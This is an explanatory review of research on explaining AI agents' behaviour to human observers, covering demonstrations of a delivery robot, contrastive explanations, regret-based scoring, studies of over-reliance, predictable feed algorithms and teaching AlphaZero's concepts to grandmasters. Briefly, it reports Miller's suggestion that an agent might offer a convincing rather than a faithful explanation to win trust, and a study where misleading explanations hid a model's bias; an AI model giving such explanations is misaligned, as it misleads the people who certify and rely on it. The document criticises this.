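# Explaining an AI system's behaviour so that demonstrations are informative and understandable

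## What it means to explain an agent's behaviour to an observer

Explaining an agent's behaviour to an observer means giving that person enough information to predict what the agent will do and to make sense of it afterwards. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions. Examples include delivery robots, game-playing programs and language models that use software tools. Observers learn partly by watching the agent act and partly from accounts of why it acted. Researchers study which actions to show observers, which accounts to give them, and how to tell whether they have understood. Most of this work belongs to explainable AI, a branch of computer science that has borrowed a good deal from psychology, philosophy and education.

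Very different people need such explanations. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, begins with an engineer who must certify a delivery robot and wants to know whether it balances speed against safety on every terrain it may meet. A driver beside an autonomous car wants to know whether the car is about to merge into a crowded lane. A new owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants to know how much clutter will make it avoid part of the room. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add manufacturers and co-workers. A mistaken idea of the agent leads the engineer to approve it too early and may lead the driver into a collision, while the owner of the vacuum cleaner only gets less use out of it.

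Observers also differ in how much behaviour they have to predict. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts explanations by whether they cover everything the agent would do, one stretch of its behaviour, or one action in one situation. The engineer needs the broadest kind and can spend days on it. The driver needs one action explained, in seconds, with no training. Owners and co-workers fall somewhere in between. They can watch the machine for weeks, but only in their own kitchen or warehouse, and they can't give it their full attention.

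The person explaining may not want the same thing as the person asking. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology, and he allows that an agent meant to win trust might sometimes do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. That is debatable even when the observer is a nervous passenger, and it would defeat the purpose when the observer is a certifying engineer, because certification exists to catch systems that do not deserve trust. Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision was good but does not necessarily describe how the agent reached it. An observer who wants to predict the agent's next decision needs the explanation.

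### A delivery robot

The technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training agents by reward. At each step, the agent is in a state, which is the situation as described to it. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can assign each state a single action or give each possible action a probability. Training aims to find an optimal policy, which collects the most total reward.

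A small example makes this concrete. Lee and his colleagues work with a simulated robot that carries a package across a grid to its destination. Every action costs it 1, crossing mud costs 3, and recharging its battery earns 3.5. Its reward function is therefore a weighted sum of features:

reward = −1 × (actions taken) − 3 × (mud crossed) + 3.5 × (battery recharged)

Only the proportions between the weights matter. Doubling all of them would leave every choice the robot makes unchanged.

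Suppose the straight path to the destination takes four actions and crosses mud once, so it costs 4 + 3 = 7. If going round the mud takes two extra actions, the detour costs 6, and the robot goes round. If it takes four extra actions, the detour costs 8, and the robot drives through the mud. The choice depends on whether the detour's extra actions cost more or less than the 3 added by the mud, not on the length of the straight path.

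Each of these trips, when shown to an observer, is a demonstration, meaning an example of the agent acting in one situation. The two demonstrations look contradictory because the robot avoids mud in one and drives into it in the other, but the same reward function produces both. Lee therefore aims to teach the reward function rather than just list the robot's moves. Each new map needs a new policy, but the weights stay the same, so an observer who understands them can in principle work out what the robot will do on a map they haven't seen. Lee assumes that observers already know which features matter and need to learn only the weights. That is reasonable for a trained engineer, but a passing pedestrian may not know that mud affects the robot's reward.

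### Inferring values from choices

An observer takes from a demonstration a mental model, an inner picture of how the agent behaves. The term is old in psychology and still in use, for example in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the paper for a workshop on mental models of generative and agentic AI. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adopts a common definition, on which a user's mental model is their understanding of what the system can and cannot do, including where its errors begin. This definition leaves out how an agent chooses between options, since an observer may know that the robot can cross mud without knowing when it will.

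To fill that gap, the observer has to infer what the agent prefers, as people often do with each other. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. The walk takes effort, so the better coffee must be worth at least that effort to them. Computer scientists call this inference inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from observed behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Similarly, an observer who sees the robot take two extra actions to stay out of mud can conclude that entering mud lowers its reward, but not yet by how much.

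*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with imitation, in which the observer learns the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. An observer who has learned only that the delivery robot goes round mud will predict a detour wherever there is mud, and will be wrong once the detour takes four actions. Knowing roughly how strongly the robot prefers to avoid mud, the observer can predict both when it will take the detour and when it won't.

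Working out why someone acted as they did is harder than it feels. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that the onlooker did not notice, or she may be behaving erratically. The problem is ill-posed, because the evidence fits many answers. People can settle on one only by making assumptions, above all that others pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, express this assumption as a calculation. They propose that people expect others to add up the likely rewards of each plan, subtract its likely costs, and follow the plan with the highest total. On this account, observers work backwards from the chosen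 plan to the rewards and costs behind it.

This account describes how people *think* others act, which Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say need not be how anyone does act. They compare it to everyday intuitions about physics, which are wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball. The intuition can fail in at least two ways that matter for AI systems. First, one action may fit several combinations of cost and reward. Perhaps the colleague does not care about coffee and likes the walk. Second, agents act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may not be the real ones; for example, the colleague may not know about the free machine.

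Mistaken beliefs are the more troublesome of the two possibilities when the agent is artificial. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an AI system as if an internal model of the world guided its behaviour, and points out that this model may not match the world. Any conclusion about what the system believes therefore rests on an assumption about how its observed behaviour relates to its internal model. For example, a delivery robot that mistakes shadows for mud would make detours on dry ground, and a careful observer would reasonably infer that it prefers to avoid shade. The simulated robot avoids this problem because it is designed to have an accurate map and always follow the best path, but neither can be taken for granted outside a simulation.

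### Why this rather than that

Demonstrations leave the observer to infer why the agent acted as it did. An explanation in words does some of this inference for them, and to do it well, it has to answer the question they have. Miller's main finding from the social sciences is that "why did P happen?" nearly always means "why did P happen *rather than Q*?", with Q left unspoken. In his example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door instead. Each of these questions needs a different answer.

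The same explanation can satisfy one listener but not another. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" satisfies a person who expected Elmo not to drink, but not one who expected him to drink tea, because thirst would have explained the tea just as well. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes up a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton that addresses this problem: an explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not happen. "The robot drove through the mud because it had a package to deliver" does not meet this condition, since the robot would also have delivered the package by going round. An explanation that does meet it is that going round would have taken four extra actions, while crossing the mud took only three.

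A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another, so it can be simpler than a full explanation. Miller notes that to explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, one need only mention the six legs. A full account of why it is a beetle would also have to cover the eyes and wings. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar case for contrastive explanations, arguing that explaining one decision is simpler than explaining how a whole model works. But the explainer has to know which alternative the observer has in mind, and has to guess when it can't ask. Guessing is easier because people tend to contrast similar things. An observer is more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?"

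Not everyone accepts that every why-question implies a contrast. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think contrastive questions come mostly from surprise. They hold that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that these questions call for an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports another objection, from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks older theories of explanation can already handle contrasts and the emphasis on them is unnecessary. Neither objection much weakens the practical advice, because a driver startled by a car's sudden lane change has a contrast in mind whichever theory is right. But Van Bouwel and Weber's point matters for the certifying engineer, who has not yet been surprised and may want to know how the robot handles mud in general. A collection of answers to "why not the other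 way?" might leave gaps in that engineer's understanding.

Lee and colleagues extend the idea from verbal explanations to demonstrations. A person watching the robot expects it to take a certain path and compares its actual path with the expected one. Here, the expected path is the counterfactual, but the term's meaning varies across this literature. Miller calls the expected alternative the "foil" and reserves "counterfactual" for an imagined case in which a cause is missing. For Saulières, a counterfactual explanation identifies the part of the agent's situation that would have to change for the agent to act differently.

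### Between the obvious and the baffling

The value of a demonstration depends on what the observer already expects. An observer who has seen the robot make its two-action detour may reasonably conclude that it dislikes mud. A second detour of the same kind would teach them nothing, because they already expect it. Lee and colleagues suppose that this observer might well expect a four-action detour too. If the robot instead drives straight through the mud, the observer learns that its dislike of mud has a limit, which they could not have learned from the detour. The usual term for how far a demonstration narrows down the observer's beliefs about the agent is informativeness.

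A demonstration can be too surprising to be useful, because observers have to fit what they see into what they already think, and that takes effort. According to Lee, observers have almost nothing to reconcile when behaviour differs too little from what they expect, and can't reconcile it all at once when it differs too much. Someone who sees the robot go through mud before they have seen it avoid any may decide that mud doesn't affect its choice of route, or that the robot is broken. Difficulty here means how hard it is for an observer with given beliefs to predict or understand a piece of behaviour. Lee argues that difficulty often rises with the amount of information a demonstration offers, and borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can manage with help but not yet alone.

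Lee gives the example of an autonomous car. A person who knows nothing about the car might first watch it drive on an open road with few turns, and only later see it cut across a lane to catch an exit, where it has to trade caution against time. An expert would find the open road tedious and should start with the exit. This is also why Lee distinguishes information gain, which is how much a demonstration should narrow an observer's beliefs, from how much those beliefs actually narrow. A novice who saw the lane change first might learn very little from it, even though its information gain would be high.

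## Deciding what the observer should be able to do and how to measure it

To find out whether a novice learned anything from watching a car change lanes, researchers must have them use what they learned, which means deciding beforehand what the novice should be able to do. Researchers have set at least five kinds of goal for observers, and an explanation that helps observers reach one can fail to help them reach another.

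The simplest goal is for the observer to predict the agent's next action, which is nearly all that the driver beside an autonomous car needs. In this task, which researchers call forward simulation, the observer sees a new situation and says what the agent will do. It is often harder to say what the agent would do if one thing about a familiar situation changed. For example, the delivery robot goes round a patch of mud every morning, which takes two extra actions, and today a parked van makes the detour two actions longer. The observer might correctly predict that the robot will now drive through the mud. Hase and Bansal (2020) call this counterfactual simulation in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The counterfactual here is the changed input, not the path the observer expected.

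The other targets require the observer to judge the agent. A warehouse manager choosing between two robots has to pick the better one, and could do so without being able to predict either one's routes. An engineer looking for a fault has to notice, for example, that the robot mistakes shadows for mud. A co-worker has to know when to rely on the robot and when to step in.

These people need different explanations. The manager should see maps on which the two robots behave differently, although such maps may be rare and show little about an ordinary working day. Knowing the robot's reward weights may help an observer predict what a working robot will do, but the weights are the same whether or not its camera mistakes shadows for mud, so they won't expose that fault. A misleading explanation can hide a fault. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable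 AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias.

### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the share of correct predictions, but it means little unless compared with the score from guessing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study of how explanation accuracy affects people's predictions, gave each participant 20 test cases split evenly between two possible decisions, so guessing would score 0.50. Someone guessing a robot's whole route across a grid would rarely be right, so a score of 0.50 on that task would be far above chance.

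Right-or-wrong scoring also treats small and large errors the same. On the map where the robot's best route is a two-action detour, that route has a reward of −6. An observer who expects the robot to take the straight path through one patch of mud has predicted a route with a reward of −7. Another, who expects four actions and two patches of mud, has predicted a route with a reward of −10. Both are wrong, but the second has misjudged the robot far more. Regret measures the size of the error by subtracting the reward of the behaviour the observer predicted from the reward of the agent's best behaviour. It is 1 for the first observer and 4 for the second.

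A study may find a difference only if it uses the finer scale. Lee taught three groups, about 200 people in total, each in a different way, and then asked them to predict routes. He found no significant difference between the groups when he scored each route as optimal or not. When he scored the same answers by regret, the group that had received tests, feedback and extra demonstrations averaged 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the group that had watched a fixed series.

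Some researchers divide regret by the absolute value of the best route's reward to get normalised regret. Lee illustrates the difference with a short trip and a long one, where an observer wrongly sends the robot through mud on both. The regret is 0.64 each time, but the normalised regret is 0.60 on the short trip and 0.43 on the long one.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Lee rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which turns the cost of an action from 1 into about 0.21 and the cost of mud from 3 into about 0.64. One needless patch of mud therefore produces a regret of 0.64 on any trip. The normalised figures fit a best route of five actions on the short trip and seven on the long one:

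short trip: 0.64 ÷ (5 × 0.212) = 0.60

long trip: 0.64 ÷ (7 × 0.212) = 0.43

Lee prefers plain regret for measuring what someone has learned, because the same misunderstanding should count the same wherever it occurs. Normalised regret is better for judging how much an error matters to the task. In his example, a ten-minute detour is negligible on a five-hour journey to a conference but serious on a ten-minute trip from the hotel. Normalising also makes comparisons fairer between agents whose rewards are on different scales. His findings on regret were the same with both measures, perhaps because his two grids were of similar size.

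Normalised regret can mislead when rewards and costs nearly cancel, so plain regret is safer in those cases. Recharging earns this robot 3.5, so a four-action route past a charging station has a total reward of −0.5. One wrong turn through mud on that route has a plain regret of 3 but a normalised regret of 6, which is ten times the figure for the short trip above.

Both kinds of regret weight an error by how much reward the agent would lose from it. That suits an engineer who wants to understand the agent's priorities, but it can badly understate the danger to a bystander. If merging and staying in lane are almost equally good for an autonomous car, another driver who predicts the wrong one has near-zero regret but may still crash. For that driver, the share of correct predictions is the better measure, with unexpected merges counted separately. It is also the only one of the three measures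 available when nobody knows the agent's reward function.

### Whether explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. They thought earlier tests had been too easy. Some explanations revealed the model's output, and people could often score well by working out the correct answer, since a decent model is usually right. So they tested people on different cases from the ones explained, chose cases on which the model was wrong as often as right, and required everyone to answer every question. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.

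Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Between them they completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions. One model judged film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and had to predict its output on an altered version. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had judged positive. Would it still do so if "sucks" became "bothers", along with a few other changes? (It did.)

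Before any explanations, students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. Of the five explanation methods, only LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input by a weighted sum of features, clearly helped across both tests on either kind of data. It raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on income but by only 1 on reviews. Another method, which showed the most similar case from a set of stored examples, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points but had no detectable effect on forward prediction, where accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Someone who ran only the forward test would have missed that method's benefit.

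The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points. It found two clear gains in twenty comparisons, but we would expect about one to look significant by chance alone. The study gives good reason not to assume that an explanation helps, but only weak reason to prefer one method to another.

Its result on ratings has held up better. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions, which is compatible with no relationship. A combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement in predictions.

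Lee also found that regret differed between teaching groups, but their answers to "Do you feel that you now understand the game strategy?" did not. In a follow-up, people who received the reward weights as numbers rated their understanding highly and predicted worst. Confidence was somewhat more informative in an earlier experiment, where participants were more confident on easier tests. This makes it useful for finding the questions people struggle with, but it doesn't show that confident people are right. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance did worse.

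Researchers still rely heavily on such ratings. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the other 30 used interviews and observation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations made people feel they understood the AI better and report trusting it more. The feeling of understanding mediated nearly all of the gain in trust (0.239 out of 0.255). If that feeling is as weakly related to people's ability to predict the AI's behaviour as Hase and Bansal's ratings were, people may have come to trust the AI more without getting any better at telling when it deserved trust.

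Prediction tests have become more common, and researchers have extended them to language models, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Because human participants are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model as the observer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. If a model predicts correctly without using the explanation, its score doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

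### Predicting the AI is not the same as deciding well

A prediction test makes people study the explanation, but at work they have something else to do and may barely glance at it. To see whether this matters, Buçinca and colleagues used the same materials in a prediction test and in a task where participants had something else to do. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI, which was right three times in four, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. For half the meals, the AI explained its judgement by showing four similar meals (which the researchers call an inductive explanation), and for the other half, by listing the ingredients it had recognised (a deductive explanation).

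In the prediction version, 183 people were told the fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision version, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Of these people, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and people trusted it more. But when its advice was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 63% when the AI that showed similar meals was wrong.

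So the prediction test missed a 15-point difference in the cases where a human check is supposed to help, and the ratings in the decision test favoured the worse explanation. The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring and accepted the AI's answer to avoid working through them. This fits a small follow-up in which eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations. Eight preferred similar meals, as people had in the prediction test.

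One nutrition task can't show that prediction tests always mislead, and here the two tests differed less on performance than on preference. But the finding has changed how careful researchers describe their results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats prediction as a minimal requirement and accepts that success at it need not improve joint decisions, which is sensible for systems that give advice. The objection largely doesn't apply to the driver and the pedestrian, because they only need to predict what the machine will do next.

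### Measuring reliance

A person advised by an AI can make two kinds of mistake: accepting bad advice, which researchers call over-reliance, and rejecting good advice, which they call under-reliance. Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts.

Overall accuracy can improve even when people don't understand the AI's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people alone detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. With a gap that wide between people and the AI, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy.

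Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their benefit and harm mostly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious, so people learned to discount it.

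In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied that people accept bad advice when checking it is not worth the effort. People will often skip an explanation if reading it takes as long as doing the task. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

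In the first study, highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected a reduction at 25 by 25 too, so the effect needed a harder task than they thought. Later studies found that over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow than a written list of turns, and when a correct answer paid more.

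The two sets of results are compatible. Spotting a path that goes through a wall takes much less work than solving a large maze. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review. Most explanations of AI advice are more like the highlighted words, so the maze result is best treated as a design target. For the delivery robot, a planned route drawn on a map with the penalty for each stretch would come close to that target, while a fluent paragraph about balancing speed and safety would not.

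More recent evidence is mixed, much as this account would predict. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations improved performance and understanding in Bayesian optimisation, a method that proposes which settings to try next, with no sign of over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI* recommends making people stop and ask why the advice might be wrong, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that an earlier intervention of this kind also made people reject correct advice more often.

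*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of an assistant that answers questions about an AI's advice, measures the two errors separately. The researchers recorded each person's own answer before showing them the advice, then counted how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was bad. People who trusted the system more and found its explanations more useful switched to correct advice more often, but they also gave up correct answers for bad advice more often, so the benefit cancelled out. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions with the AI.

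Few studies measure any of this. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies that measured whether users understood the model's behaviour and only two that measured reliance. It defines reliance as willingness to hand over control, which doesn't distinguish a doctor who defers wisely from one who always defers.

### Fixing the target before designing the explanation

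It is easier to be honest about what an explanation should achieve before anyone has built one. The steps below use the engineer who must certify the delivery robot as an example.

1. Write down the decision the observer faces and how long they have to make it. The engineer must approve the robot for a particular site, or refuse, within a few days.
2. Turn that decision into targets, and test each one separately. The engineer has to predict routes on unseen maps and also has to catch faults, so some test maps should contain a planted fault, such as a shadow that the robot mistakes for mud.
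3. Make the test as much like the real decision as the budget allows. If only a prediction test is affordable, count failure as a reason to reject the explanation and success as a reason to test further.
4. Choose the score and the comparison. Regret suits the engineer, who is learning the robot's priorities. The comparison group should see the same demonstrations without the explanation or, if the system gives advice, the same advice with only its confidence.
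5. Include cases in which the system is wrong, and report them separately from the rest.
6. Set the pass mark in advance, and don't let ratings of trust or understanding make up for missing it.

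## Checking whether the behaviour can be learned from examples

Before choosing demonstrations, it is worth checking whether any demonstrations could get an observer to pass the test. Some behaviour follows a rule that almost nobody would guess from examples, however well chosen. For example, a social media feed might rank posts by the share of their punctuation that is commas. This rule is easy to program, and easy to apply once known. But people scrolling through the feed would look at each post's likes, date and politics, and would probably never think of commas.

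In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) used this feed and 24 others to test a theory about which algorithms people can learn to predict. They claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned, however complex its internal workings.

### Three conditions

The conditions come from a standard account of how people form a mental model. In this account, people notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into an idea, and apply that idea to new cases. Each condition makes one of these steps possible.

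An algorithm is available if its concept comes readily to mind when people see what it does. Ranking by likes is available because every post displays its likes and people expect feeds to favour popular posts. Another feed ranks posts by the proportion of odd digits in their counts, such as likes and views. Those counts are just as visible, but people don't think to check how many of the digits are odd.

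An algorithm is compact if people can hold it in mind as one idea. It can have many inputs, since people readily group likes, views and reposts together as "engagement". One feed that isn't compact takes a post's likes, subtracts twenty times its retweets and divides the result by its views. The formula is short and its inputs are all visible, but it doesn't correspond to any idea people already have.

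An algorithm is "aligned" here if it applies the concept as the person would, although the term more commonly refers to whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended. One feed uses a language model to rank posts by how caring they are, but the model is not very accurate on political posts. Someone who correctly guesses that the feed favours caring posts will still make wrong predictions about those posts.

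A complex algorithm can meet all three conditions. One feed ranks posts by GPT-4o's ratings of their writing quality. No user could follow how this large language model works, but people can recognise good writing and mostly agree with the ratings. The comma feed needs only a simple count, but it fails because it is not available.

### The experiment with 25 feeds

Popowski and colleagues preregistered an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 of them to each feed. Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with no information about how the algorithm had ranked them. The feed began with twelve posts, six from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and participants could add more. They then answered ten practice questions, each asking which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each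 one whether they were right. Finally, they answered 30 test questions without feedback, on which guessing would score 50%.

People were right 85% of the time on the five feeds that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time on the other twenty. The lowest average among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the rest was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions gave no detectable benefit.

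The researchers also asked participants to describe the rule they had used. Only 133 of the 1,250 described something close to the real one, and 125 of those had seen one of the five predictable feeds. People who had the rule exactly right scored 97.5%, while people who had it completely wrong scored 55%. The main difficulty was therefore finding the rule, because people who found it could nearly always apply it. Among participants whose feed ignored engagement, 44% thought it mattered.

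This suggests that a short verbal explanation would easily fix some of the failures. Telling people "It counts commas" would probably make the comma feed predictable. No explanation that short would help with the feed that combines views, retweets, likes, toxicity and factual tone in a complicated formula.

Some people predicted well for the wrong reasons. One participant, whose feed used the formula with likes, retweets and views, put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time. Two people whose feed counted first-person pronouns had nearly perfect scores because they gave lower ranks to posts from 15 to 17 days earlier. These shortcuts worked only because of coincidences in the sample of posts. The engineer testing observers of the delivery robot could have the same problem if every muddy map also involved a long trip. Some of the test maps should therefore have mud on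 a short trip, or a long trip without mud.

### How far the "if and only if" holds

The three conditions are sufficient almost by definition, because anyone who has thought of the right concept, can hold it in mind and applies it just as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The experiment's new finding is that ordinary people can find such concepts within minutes. But Popowski and colleagues had already tried the same five feeds in an earlier version of the study, so success the second time was not very surprising. The questions were also easier than real life, because each one paired a post from the top of the ranking with one from the bottom.

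The evidence that all three conditions are necessary is weaker. In several of the feeds that fail alignment, the researchers randomly swapped some posts, which would lower the score of even someone who knew the rule. They also made their own yes-or-no judgements about whether each feed met each condition, although they accept that all three are matters of degree. They call some of the feeds "quite contrived", since few useful algorithms would fail all three.

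The earlier study shows how much depends on those labels. The researchers had labelled one feed, which ranked posts by likes divided by views, as not compact, yet people predicted it significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many participants had relied on other features that happened to correlate with the ratio. In a follow-up, they chose posts without those correlations, and accuracy fell. They then left this feed out of the main experiment, partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case of compactness. They report all this openly and their explanation is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute when researchers can reclassify or drop the cases that don't fit it.

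The delivery robot is a possible counterexample. Its reward function combines three features with different weights, which doesn't look much more compact than the formula with likes, retweets and views. But Lee's best-taught group predicted its routes with an average regret well below the penalty for crossing one patch of mud unnecessarily. Those participants had carefully chosen demonstrations and feedback, and they did not have to discover which features mattered. People may therefore be able to learn a trade-off between a few features if they already know which ones matter.

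The experiment also covered only one kind of algorithm, in a session of about 20 minutes, and did not include personalised feeds or feeds that change over time. Popowski and colleagues add that spotting an algorithm's errors often requires knowing how it works internally, so an algorithm could meet all three conditions and still be hard to check for faults. For now, the theory is more useful as a checklist than as a law.

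### Checking the robot before teaching it

Popowski and colleagues suggest how designers could measure each condition, though they have not tried these measures. For availability, they would show people some examples, ask what rules might explain them, and count how often people mention the right features. For compactness, they suggest measuring the length of the shortest description of the behaviour. For alignment, they would ask people to apply the intended concept and compare their answers with the algorithm's.

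The engineer could do this with a handful of colleagues and a dozen of the robot's trips. If few colleagues mention mud, the engineer should tell observers about it before showing them any demonstrations. If the shortest accurate description of the robot's routes includes a page of exceptions, a few demonstrations will convey only part of its behaviour, and the engineer should decide which part observers need. If colleagues who know the rule still predict the wrong routes because the robot mistakes shadows for mud, more examples of how it treats mud would not help them. Someone would have to fix the camera or warn observers about shadows.

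### When the agent has a concept that people lack

People who fail to predict the comma feed still know what a comma is. Teaching is harder when an agent relies on an idea that no human has, as may be true of programs that play a game better than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that only the program had and tried to teach them to people. They first released the work as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

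AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the continuation AlphaZero chose with those along worse ones it had considered. They searched for a set of weights, one for each activation, that made the weighted sum higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the worse ones. They favoured sets in which most weights were zero, so that each would capture mainly one idea. They treat each set as a concept, such as making one's pieces more active. Reversing the comparison finds things a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves.

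Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The same student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, 50 passes through a small set of positions taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

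The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's activations, first using positions from AlphaZero's games and then positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

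Filtering by teachability could be useful well beyond chess, because a network can test thousands of lessons before a person has to try any. But people may still be unable to learn a concept that a network can learn from examples.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles illustrating each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterwards solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples alone. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

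| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. (The fourth grandmaster's published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight after teaching, the same on three and worse on two. All 13 had passed the test with the network, so passing it did not guarantee that a person would learn a concept from four examples.

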